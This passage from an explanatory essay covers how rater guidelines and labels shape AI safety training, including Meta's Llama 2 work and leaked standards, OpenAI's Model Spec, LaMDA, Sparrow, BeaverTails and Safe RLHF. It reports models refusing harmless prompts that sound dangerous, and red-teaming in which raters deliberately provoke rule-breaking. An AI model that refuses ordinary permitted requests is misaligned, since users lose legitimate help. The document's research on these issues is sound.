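| Hateful and harmful activities | Defamation, self-harm, eating disorders, discrimination |
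| Unqualified advice | Medical, financial and legal advice |

Raters wrote prompts that might lead the model into one of these areas. They also varied the style of attack, for example by using a false premise, misspelling words, invoking authority or asking the model to play a role. This gave Meta some control over what the prompts covered, which Anthropic had left largely to its raters' imaginations. But the list also limits what raters look for, although Meta revised it as researchers found new risks. None of the published examples covers spying on a family member, so a rater would have to decide whether the parent's request belonged under harmful activities, legal advice or no category.

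Meta then said that a good answer should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks of what the user wants to do, and finally offer further information if possible. For the parent, this might mean asking whether the girl is in danger, explaining that she may stop confiding in them if she discovers the app, and describing controls that the family could set up openly. Answer B comes close to this. A flat refusal would skip all three steps, so raters following Meta's guidelines had a reason to mark it down that raters on Anthropic's harm task had not been given.

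Llama 2's answers partly match the recipe in the guidelines. When someone asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the model wrote one about a robbed traveler. After safety training, the model refused, explained why such emails are wrong and possibly illegal, and suggested finding honest ways to communicate. The guidelines probably contributed to this change, but the developers also used other methods to make the answers safer.

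A written standard also made it easier to check raters' work, because very different conversations can be checked against the same rules. Anthropic had found this checking hard with open conversations. At Meta, content managers reviewed the demonstrations that raters wrote and approved them only if they matched the guidelines. The managers corrected small problems themselves and rejected answers that needed major changes.

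Even so, the model sometimes reacted to alarming words and missed their meaning. Meta's researchers wrote 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a candy. Llama 2 refused these much more often than ordinary requests, which it mistakenly refused about 0.05% of the time. The rate of mistaken refusals rose on both sets as the researchers added safety data. Raters may have understood the difference between requests that are dangerous and those that only sound dangerous, but the model did not always learn it from their labels.

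### Where leaked guidelines draw the line

Much of the public evidence about more recent guidelines comes from leaks. For example, the magazine *Inc.* uncovered the safety guidelines of Surge AI, a company that hires raters for AI developers, including through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. The document covers subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence, and Futurism described some of its examples. Surge last updated it in July 2024.

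Another such policy is Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that Reuters reported on in August 2025. The Reuters article appeared in Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots, so its rules applied to raters as well as other employees.

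Both documents rely largely on pairs of similar cases, one acceptable and the other not. The last column below gives the apparent reason for each distinction.

| Document | Acceptable | Unacceptable | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | A joke about gay people that neither insults them nor puts them at risk | An essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda | Whether the text demeans or endangers a protected group |
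| Surge AI | A general explanation of how intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances | A reply to "how do I break into an office building?" | How practical the answer is |
| Meta | A false story about a British royal's health, with a statement that it is untrue | The same story without that statement | Whether the text admits that it is false |
| Meta | A picture of someone hurting an old man by punching or kicking him | A picture of the attack that shows death or gore | How severe the violence is |

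Pairs like these tell a rater more than a general ban on hateful or dangerous content. Some of the tests are also very easy to apply. Raters should rarely disagree, for example, about whether a story carries a disclaimer. But this can still be a poor test of harm, because the disclaimer may not prevent it. A reader can copy the story about the royal without the disclaimer, and the person it describes might object to it in either form.

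Other distinctions leave more to the rater's judgment. Surge's "general, high-level explanation" of how to get into a building answers much of the forbidden question, and raters could reasonably disagree about where it becomes too specific. Futurism also points out that the guidelines discourage anything "illegal", although laws differ between countries. Secretly monitoring a sixteen-year-old may be legal in some places but not others, and the rater usually won't know where the parent lives.

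Some of Meta's rules resemble those a social network uses to decide which posts to remove. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, objected to this in Reuters's article. She was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbot write a passage arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, which the standards allowed as an exception to their ban on hate speech. Douek considered a chatbot producing such material to be a different question, both morally and technically, from a platform letting a user post it. Meta did not comment on the example.

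Surge played down the document, telling *Inc.* that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It said the examples were deliberately provocative because a model has to learn what danger looks like to avoid it. If that is correct, the examples show how a large supplier of raters has thought about harm, but not which rules its raters applied to any particular assistant. The leak also does not connect the guidelines to a specific model.

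### The Model Spec and the people who label data

OpenAI was more open in May 2024, when it published the first draft of the Model Spec. It said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended to use the document as guidelines for "researchers and AI trainers" who work on RLHF, a group that includes raters. The draft drew on documentation OpenAI was already using. The company also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the text.

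The draft contained broad objectives, firmer rules, and default behaviors for cases where nobody had given other instructions. It also included paired examples, such as one in which the assistant should refuse to give tips on getting away with shoplifting but should list common methods for a shop owner who asks what to look out for. The two cases differ in the user's apparent purpose, although much of the information is the same. OpenAI accepted that a thief could pretend to own a shop, and treated this as misuse by the user, which it could punish by acting against the user's account.

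A rater could try to apply the 2024 draft to the worried parent. Its rules included protecting people's privacy, which supports answer B. Its defaults included assuming the user's best intentions and being as helpful as possible without overstepping, which somewhat supports answer A. Since the defaults had to be consistent with the rules, the rater should prefer answer B if the privacy rule protects a child from her own parent. The rater would still need some basis for deciding whether it does.

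OpenAI has since changed how it describes the Spec. The October 2025 version consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, apart from an overview for human readers. In a March 2026 post, however, OpenAI wrote that the Spec was primarily for people, and listed its employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not raters. The post also called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior OpenAI wants and leaves out most of how the company produces it. The post adds that the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions.

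The Spec is best understood as a public statement of the OpenAI policy that rater guidelines should follow. Raters may work from a longer private document that fills in details the Spec leaves open. OpenAI can also train models on written rules without having raters apply them to each answer.

The Spec still helps show where a company's rules depart from a rater's likely intuitions. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The answer that follows the rules supplies the plan, and an answer that first asks the user to justify the business ethically breaks them. A rater who blames tobacco companies for millions of deaths might well prefer the second answer. Developers' rules also differ from one another. The Llama 2 demonstration about a brutal roast taught the model to refuse, whereas OpenAI gives a request to be roasted as an example of what the model should generally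 go along with. Both positions are published, so readers can see the disagreement and debate it.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* also proposes a test of whether a rule is clear enough. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rule, though OpenAI allows for judgment calls at the margins. This is close to what an agreement rate measures. The test is easiest to pass with easy examples. In a related complaint about the latest revision, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach a reader or a model how to handle difficult cases.

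In that revision, published on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the rules about style, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". This brings back some of the discretion that written rules were meant to reduce, but gives it to the model. OpenAI still has the final say, because it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

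### Applying a bad rule faithfully

A rater who follows a written policy closely will also follow its mistakes. Meta's standards, for example, allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors and prohibited only more explicitly sexual descriptions of children under 13. Most people asked to choose the more harmful of two answers would have rejected such a conversation immediately, but a rater applying the standards would have had to treat it as acceptable.

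This happened even though the document was long and senior staff had reviewed it. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Other raters may outweigh one person's strange opinion, but a mistake in the guidelines affects the labels of everyone who follows them. The more consistently raters apply the guidelines, the more often they repeat the mistake.

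Reuters did not report how many raters had applied the passage or whether their labels had changed a model, so it is unclear how far the mistake spread. Journalists had earlier found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, which fits the written rule, but this behavior could also have come from the models' other training or from weak enforcement.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic. He told Reuters that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them, and that the company prohibited sexualized roleplay between adults and minors. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. If Stone was right about the policies, Meta had two contradictory written positions, and a rater can only apply the one they have been given.

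The standards also included a caveat that partly defended their more permissive examples: the answers they described were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", only acceptable to Meta. A rater comparing two acceptable answers could still choose the safer one, but the standards would give no reason to do so, and the rater might choose the other if it seemed friendlier or more engaging. Raters given a minimum standard therefore also need instructions for ranking the answers that meet it.

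Meta revised the rules fairly quickly. Later in 2025, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that contractors were reportedly using, and Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarized them. The guidelines barred content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. They also barred advice to minors about intimate physical contact, and romantic roleplay if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one. Chatbots could still discuss abuse as a subject. The rules now distinguished between answers by what they would do, which makes sense because a ban on the whole subject might leave a child who wanted to report abuse with only a refusal.

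This supports the argument that companies can correct written rules, but Meta removed the passages only after a reporter had read them, in the same month that Reuters sent its questions. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated document. Outsiders learned about the later guidelines through another leak.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep such texts private. Interconnects notes that contracts with data suppliers often restrict what a developer can disclose about its preference data, and similar terms may cover the instructions. A detailed list of forbidden answers could also help people get around the rules. These reasons seem weaker for the general principles and main examples, which OpenAI has published since 2024 while keeping its private details private. Secrecy also weakens the claim that written rules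 make a company accountable. Managers can use a secret policy to hold raters to account for their labels, but the parent who gets a refusal, or the daughter whose messages someone else reads, cannot find out what the rule was or argue against it.

Raters could provide some of the missing scrutiny, since they read the rules every day. InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers about edge cases in a shared chat room. A company could extend this by asking raters to apply the policy as written and separately report any rule they believe is wrong. The labels would stay consistent, and the people most likely to notice a passage like Meta's could alert the company before it reached a reporter.

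## Asking raters whether one specific rule was broken

Even when a rater applies a detailed policy, a comparison records only which answer the rater chose. If the rater rejects answer A, about hiding a monitoring app, the developer can't tell whether the rater objected to the invasion of privacy or to the possible illegality.

A developer can instead ask for a rule-violation judgment, in which the rater sees one rule and decides whether an answer broke it. Answer A clearly breaks a rule such as "do not help users secretly monitor other people", and the rater can say so without deciding whether a refusal would be better for the family. Google's researchers used an early version of this method for LaMDA. Later in 2022, DeepMind, also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, developed it further for a chatbot called Sparrow.

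### LaMDA's rules and its single safety score

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, listed rules that the model's answers should never break. They based the list on Google's published AI principles, wrote it with American society in mind, and grouped the rules under three objectives:

| Objective | Examples of prohibited content |
|---|---|
| Avoid creating risks of harm | Instructions for violent assault, medical claims, investment advice, gratuitous profanity |
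| Avoid unjust impacts on people | Slurs, comparing a group to insects, claims that one group is less intelligent than another |
| Avoid harmful misinformation and very divisive opinions | Conspiracy theories, contradicting medical consensus, supporting a political party |

Like Meta's published examples, the list does not mention secret surveillance.

Participants held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in others the participants tried to provoke an unsafe answer. Three raters then marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether each of LaMDA's answers violated each objective. An answer scored 1 for safety only if at least two of the three raters marked "no" for every objective, and 0 otherwise.

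Raters judged 48,348 answers in this way and found 6,538 unsafe. These included 5,570 cases of harm, 2,560 of bias and 1,260 of misinformation, with some answers violating several objectives. LaMDA learned to predict only the combined score. Before replying to a user, it generated several candidate answers and discarded those whose predicted safety score was below a threshold.

The raters had therefore recorded which objective each answer violated, but the training discarded this information. An answer that recommended a particular investment and one that compared immigrants to insects both scored 0. Thoppilan and colleagues called the single score "a key limitation" because it made it hard to separate the objectives or weight them differently.

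### How DeepMind trained Sparrow on 23 rules

DeepMind kept the rules separate for Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could look up evidence with Google Search. DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022, in *Building safer dialogue agents*, but considered it a proof of concept and not ready for release, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) broke down three broad goals for Sparrow, being helpful, correct and harmless, into 23 rules. They drew on rules from earlier DeepMind work, research on the harms of language models, and advice from legal and other experts. Some rules prohibited threats, insults and stereotypes, others prohibited giving medical advice or pretending to be human, and one prohibited harm in general.

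DeepMind gave a rater one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. For the rule against medical advice, a rater might describe a bad headache and press Sparrow to name a drug and a dose. Raters then answered a question that began "Did Sparrow follow the rule". DeepMind collected 14,576 dialogues with these judgments.

Unlike Anthropic, which had mostly let raters choose what to attack, DeepMind could decide how many attacks each rule received. This mattered because raters who tried to provoke harm in general concentrated on a few kinds, especially dangerous medical advice. To learn more about how Sparrow handled stereotypes, the researchers could assign the rule against them to more raters.

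The developers used the judgments to train a rule reward model. It takes the text of a rule and a dialogue, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. A single model handles all the rules, so examples of insults can also help it recognize threats.

Training on rule-violation judgments alone would have encouraged evasive refusals, because "I can't answer that" breaks few rules. DeepMind therefore also asked raters to choose the best of several answers, and trained a separate preference reward model on these choices. It combined the two reward models in two ways.

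When Sparrow replied to a user, it generated eight candidate answers, and the system multiplied each answer's preference score by its scores for following the rules. Suppose only one rule is relevant and both scores run from 0 to 1. An appealing answer that probably breaks the rule might score 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, while a duller answer that probably follows it might score 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. The system would choose the duller answer.

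The second applied during reinforcement learning, where DeepMind added the scores:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and invalid formatting

The researchers had trained the two reward models separately, so they first put the scores on a common scale. Averaging the rule scores penalizes a single violation less than multiplying them would. If 20 rules count equally, each makes up only a twentieth of the average, so an answer that raters like could still earn a high reward despite badly breaking one rule. The effect of one violation therefore depends on a formula that raters never see, much as the balance between helpfulness and harm did for earlier assistants.

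After training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of the dialogues in which raters tried to make it do so. The original dialogue model had broken them about three times as often, according to a DeepMind blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022). The rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

### Testing specific rules against harm in general

The 8% figure can't show whether asking about specific rules was better than asking about harm in general, because DeepMind changed several things at once. Glaese and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing raters' judgments of specific harms with their judgments of harm in general.

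They first looked at agreement, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts. It was 0.53 for specific harms and 0.37 for harm in general. Raters agreed more on the narrower questions, but plenty of disagreement remained. Even a short rule contains words that people interpret differently, so two raters can reasonably disagree about whether "you should probably rest" is medical advice.

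The researchers then tested whether a model could learn more from the specific judgments. They used a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose someone picks one dialogue at random that contains a violation and one that doesn't. AUC is the probability that the classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, gives the violation the higher score. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. On 538 dialogues, the results were:

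| Training data | Rule-specific classifiers | General harm classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-specific classifiers did better with half the data than the general classifier with all of it. Human labels are expensive, so this is a strong practical argument for asking raters about one rule at a time. The general classifier had to learn to group medical advice, slurs and threats under one label, although they have little in common as text.

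But these results don't show that the rules identified the right harms. As with InstructGPT's narrower questions, whoever wrote the rules had already made the main moral decision. A rater who thinks a sensible answer about a headache does more good than harm would still have to report a violation. In 19 cases, raters identified harm that none of the specific rules covered.

### Tracing failures and changing the weights

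Separate labels also help developers find out why a model fails. Training made Sparrow more resistant to attacks on most rules, but it helped little with the rules on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suspected that search was partly responsible, because Sparrow often found convincing web pages about medical questions and raters' comparisons had taught it to use evidence. With only a general harm score, the researchers might have seen that Sparrow was still unsafe without noticing that teaching it to use evidence may have encouraged it to give medical advice.

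Separate rule scores also let a developer change how much each rule counts after raters have finished. A company adapting an assistant for nurses might want to keep the rule against insults but relax the one against medical advice. It could lower the medical rule's weight and use the new weighting to choose among candidate answers the same day, though changing the answers the assistant generates would require more reinforcement learning. LaMDA's combined safety score would not allow this reweighting, because it doesn't record which objective an answer violated.

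This flexibility is useful when people agree that a harm occurred but disagree about how serious it is. Two developers could use the same labels and give privacy very different weights. If they published those weights, critics could see exactly where they differed. Someone still has to choose the weights, and raters' answers about individual rules provide little guidance, because a rater who reports that answer A broke a privacy rule hasn't said whether this is worse than leaving a parent without help.

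### Judging a fact and judging a violation

A developer checking a rule against medical advice can ask raters whether an answer contains medical advice or whether it broke the rule. If the rule prohibits all medical advice, both questions should have the same answer. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people answer these two kinds of question differently.

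The researchers invented four simple rules, each broken by any of three features. They recruited 3,373 participants through Mechanical Turk and assigned them to different versions of the task. In the factual version, participants saw an image or a comment and marked which of the three features it had. They did not know that a rule existed, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a participant marked at least one feature. In the normative version, participants read the rule, judged whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each version.

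| Code | Features that broke it | Extra violations in the factual version, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; poorly groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
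| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

Suppose 20 people see a photo of a dog with its teeth showing, which may be growling or about to catch a ball, and 12 say yes when asked whether the dog appears aggressive. Another 20 see the same photo and learn that an apartment building bans dogs that appear aggressive, but only 9 say that this dog violates the ban. These numbers are invented, but the gap of 15 percentage points is typical of the study's results for dogs. A majority vote would ban this dog if raters were asked the factual question, but not if they were asked the normative one.

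The method of counting violations does not fully explain the gap. In the factual version, an item counted as a violation if it had any of the three features, so participants had three chances to condemn it. But they were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations. An outfit may seem revealing in an office but ordinary at a party, so knowing the setting could have affected judgments in the normative version. The researchers told a third group the setting but not the rule, and this group's judgments still differed from the normative ones. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

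The researchers suggested that people give whoever they are judging the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly describing a dog as aggressive is a factual error, but wrongly deciding that it violates the building's code might force its owner to move, so people may want stronger evidence before they report a violation.

Models trained on the factual labels were also more likely to report a violation where people saw none, and less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on violations. Accuracy fell about as much as when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or removed 50% to 95% of the data. For online comments, switching from factual to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

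The results on comments are probably the most relevant to chat assistants. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different judgments in the two versions, compared with 37.8% of meals. The differences were usually greater for items that people found hard to judge, which are also the cases where a developer most needs help from raters.

Sparrow's raters answered the normative kind of question, because they saw the rule and judged whether Sparrow had followed it. LaMDA's raters also judged whether an answer violated an objective, so the study is not evidence that either project's labels were too harsh. It is more relevant to checklists like the one in InstructGPT's evaluations, where raters marked whether an output contained violent content. If a developer used those answers to enforce a ban on violent content, the assistant might refuse to write a war story that most people applying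 the same ban would have allowed.

It is also unclear whether raters give a chatbot the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly marking one of Sparrow's answers as a violation doesn't force anyone to move out, so raters may be less reluctant to do it. To find out, a developer could ask similar raters both kinds of question about the same answers.

Balagopalan and colleagues treated the normative labels as the right target for a system meant to reproduce human judgments of violations. For some subjects, such as instructions for making weapons, a developer might prefer the stricter factual labels and accept more mistaken refusals. But it should choose that strictness deliberately. Otherwise, the wording of the question put to raters could determine how often the assistant refuses.

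### Long rulebooks, hidden bias and bad rules

Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that people can keep only a few rules in mind at once. Each rater can concentrate on one rule instead, but this requires many more judgments. Checking all 14,576 dialogues against each of Sparrow's 23 rules would take more than 335,000. If raters judge only the rule they were trying to make Sparrow break, they may never record an insult that appears in a conversation about medicine. The problem would be far worse for a document as long as Meta's 200 pages of chatbot standards, and it is one reason developers later had models do much of this checking.

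Some harms also become visible only when someone looks at many answers together. The Winogender test measures whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Although Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, its bias score on this test rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training, where 0 would mean no bias on average. A single answer that assumes a nurse is a woman may break no rule, and a rater who sees only that answer has little reason to object.

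Thoppilan and colleagues described the same difficulty with LaMDA. A model might rarely refer to women as CEOs when it discusses management, even if none of its answers violates a safety objective. Adding raters or clarifying the rules would not solve this as long as each rater judges one conversation at a time. Developers need separate tests that compare many answers, and they can't easily turn the results into labels for individual answers.

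Developers can use this method to enforce bad rules as easily as good ones, as Glaese and colleagues pointed out. A government could write a rule against criticizing its leaders, and raters would probably agree on violations more often than they agree about harm, since criticism is fairly easy to recognize. The resulting reward model might well have a high AUC. Developers could use DeepMind's catch-all rule against harm to find some conflicts between the written rules and raters' own judgment, by looking for answers that followed every specific rule but that raters still considered harmful.

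## Adding a separate safe-or-unsafe label to each comparison

Suppose both answers to the worried parent are bad. One explains how to hide the monitoring app, and the other gives the same explanation but adds that spying can damage trust. A rater who has to choose will probably mark the first as more harmful. The second then enters training as the "preferred" answer, even if the rater thinks no parent should receive it.

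Some developers also ask raters to label each answer, on its own, as safe or unsafe. Unlike a rule-violation judgment, this absolute safety label covers every kind of harm at once. Meta collected such labels for Llama 2, and researchers at Peking University built three projects around them.

### Why "less harmful" does not mean "acceptable"

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores. Suppose a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons gives scores of 2 and 1 to two careful replies to the parent, and −5 and −6 to two sets of instructions for poisoning a colleague. The gap is 1 in both pairs, so the prediction is the same, and the loss is 0.31 for each pair if the rater prefers the first answer in each.

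If the model instead gave 2 and 1 to the poisoning instructions and −5 and −6 to the careful replies, the loss would be exactly the same. For any constant c:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't establish a common scale for all prompts, or the point on that scale where acceptable answers begin.

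Adding the same constant c to the scores of all possible answers to a prompt matters little in ordinary RLHF. Reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between those scores, so the best strategy stays the same. But a developer needs a meaningful zero to decide whether the best of several candidate answers is good enough to send, or to set a limit on harm. Meta's 0.15 cutoff, below which the safety score replaced the helpfulness score, is one such limit.

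In practice, the zero point of a model trained only on comparisons is not random, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A style of answer that wins thousands of comparisons therefore tends to score well everywhere. Touvron and colleagues asked three raters to grade single answers on a seven-point scale, and their reward models' scores rose with the grades. But this doesn't show which grade is good enough. If most of the answers in the training data were dangerous, an answer could score well above average and still be dangerous.

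### What Meta's labels recorded

In Meta's safety task, raters chose the safer of two answers and also labeled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained two versions of the safety reward model, one using only the comparisons and one with an extra loss term that taught it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The table shows how often each version agreed with the rater's choice.

| Labels in the pair | Share of safety data | Comparisons only | With safety labels |
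|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| All pairs | 100% | 63.7% | 64.5% |

In 82% of the pairs, both answers had the same label, so the rater was not choosing between a safe answer and an unsafe one. In more than a third, the chosen answer was labeled unsafe.

The reward model predicted raters' choices very well when only one answer was safe, but not much better than chance otherwise. Raters choosing between two safe answers may be judging something other than safety. Consistent with this, Meta found that mixing in 10% helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs where both answers were safe.

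The labels barely improved how well the model predicted comparisons, but they made its scores much more useful for filtering. With a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. This roughly fits the argument about constants, since the comparisons already provide the order and the labels add information about where zero belongs. Some of the gain could also come from the model being stricter overall and flagging more safe answers as unsafe, which these figures don't measure.

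The labels also let Meta exclude pairs in which the rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one. Some of these pairs probably contained mistakes. Meta had asked for the safest answer, so a rater who labeled A unsafe and B safe, then chose A, had contradicted themselves.

Meta's stated reason was that it believes people prefer safer answers, but it removed every comparison that conflicts with this belief, so the remaining data can't test it. Suppose a rater thinks the worried parent is right to look at the messages. If they judge safety by their own standard, they label answer A safe, and Meta keeps the comparison. If they know that the guidelines count hidden monitoring as unsafe, they may label A unsafe but still choose it as the better answer, and Meta then discards the comparison. The rule therefore removes dissent from raters who apply Meta's standard accurately but disagree with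 it.

The reward model learns nothing from these raters, and the remaining raters look more unanimous than the whole group was. The table's percentages also leave out the discarded pairs, so they don't show how common such disagreement was. Meta could have kept the pairs in a separate file and asked the raters for their reasons, which would have helped it tell mistakes from moral objections.

### Ranking the same answers twice

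*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers took provocative questions from existing collections, including Anthropic's red-team data, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer them. About 70 raters then judged the answers in two stages.

In the first stage, a rater checked a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation. The answer counted as safe only if the exchange posed no risk in any category. In the second stage, raters saw several answers to the same question with their safety labels and ranked the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

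The guidelines apply fairly directly to the worried parent. Under privacy, they say that "even relatives must be refused", since the model does not know who the user's family members are. This passage is mainly about requests for private details such as a home address, but a rater would probably apply it to answer A and label that answer unsafe. For the helpfulness ranking, the guidelines tell raters to ignore law and morality because "what is important is to get the job done!" The same rater should therefore rank answer A first for helpfulness and answer B first for harmlessness.

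The harmlessness guidelines also cover evasive refusals, which count as safe but rank below answers with advice, facts and moral guidance. Answer B would rank above "I can't answer that", although both would be labelled safe.

Like Meta, the Peking researchers assumed that safe answers should always rank above unsafe ones, and in the guidelines they called any other order "a logical error". But this rule applied only to the harmlessness ranking, so a rater who thought the parent deserved answer A could still rank it first for helpfulness. Raters could also flag a safety label they considered wrong and rank the answers by their own view of what was safe. The research team then reviewed the case and made the final decision.

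For the first two weeks, raters labeled and ranked answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers so much about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful question that much of the ranking data was unusable, so the researchers split the task into two stages. Dividing harm into 14 categories raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

The larger version of BeaverTails contains 333,963 safety labels, covering 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Raters agreed with one another at quite different rates:

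| Judgment | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% |
| Which answer is more helpful | 62.39% |
| Which answer is less harmful | 60.91% |

Raters still agree much more on the safety labels than on the harmlessness comparisons after a correction for chance. They labeled about 55% of answers unsafe, so random labels in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time, while random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement is about 0.63 for the labels and 0.22 for the comparisons.

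These figures suggest that comparisons are not easier than absolute judgments, although people often defend them on those grounds. But many of Alpaca's answers were obviously safe or unsafe, whereas ranking two burglary plans by harmfulness requires much finer distinctions. Raters might agree no more often on labels for borderline answers than they do on comparisons.

### Using the label to fix a zero point

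*Safe RLHF*, a companion project by much of the same team, used both kinds of judgment to train a model. Its main example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies and is complete and well organized. The other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Raters should prefer the first for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness, and label the first unsafe and the second safe.

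A rater who has to make one overall choice must weigh helpfulness against safety. When the researchers asked for a single choice, raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The researchers' approval rate for raters' work in spot checks also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. Separate judgments improved agreement only modestly, but the improvement suggests that part of the disagreement in ordinary comparisons comes from raters weighing harm and helpfulness differently.

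The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness ranking and a second model, called a cost model, on the harmlessness ranking. The cost model gives each answer a cost C, which is higher for more harmful answers. Each answer also has a sign s from its safety label, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. With σ(z) standing for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the cost model's loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(C_more − C_less) − ln σ(s_more × C_more) − ln σ(s_less × C_less)

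Here "more" and "less" refer to the more and less harmful answers. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two penalize the model for giving a negative cost to an unsafe answer or a positive cost to a safe one.

The effect is easy to see if the earlier scores become costs for the two answers about serial killers:

| Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Ranking term | Label terms | Total loss |
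|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| −5 | −6 | 0.31 | 5.01 | 5.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.26 |

The ranking term is the same in every row. The label terms make the total very high in the second row, because the model has given an unsafe answer a strongly negative cost. The total is lowest in the third row, where zero falls between the costs of the two answers.

The researchers treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labeling an answer unsafe counts as judging it more harmful than this imaginary answer. This lets the labels fit into the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that all raters share roughly the same boundary, which the 14 written categories are supposed to provide.

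With a zero in place, the developer can treat safety as a limit instead of one more quality to trade off. Ideally, no answer would ever have a cost above 0. The researchers considered this too difficult to guarantee and put the limit on the average:

maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness score, and d sets a safety margin. In the second and third rounds of training, the average cost had to be −3 or lower. A limit on the average can still allow serious failures. With no margin, for example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 would satisfy the limit, even though the tenth answer might be very dangerous.

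To enforce the limit, the training procedure maximizes:

average R − λ × (average C + d)

The multiplier λ gives harm more weight when the average cost is above the limit and less when it is below. The researchers compared this with seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even moderate weights gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier. Developers who use this method no longer have to decide how to weigh harm against helpfulness, but they still choose the categories and the margin, which are also moral decisions.

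After three rounds, raters labeled 2.45% of the model's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Human judges also found the model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, rating it 364 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Under the standard formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

### Whether labels are enough without comparisons

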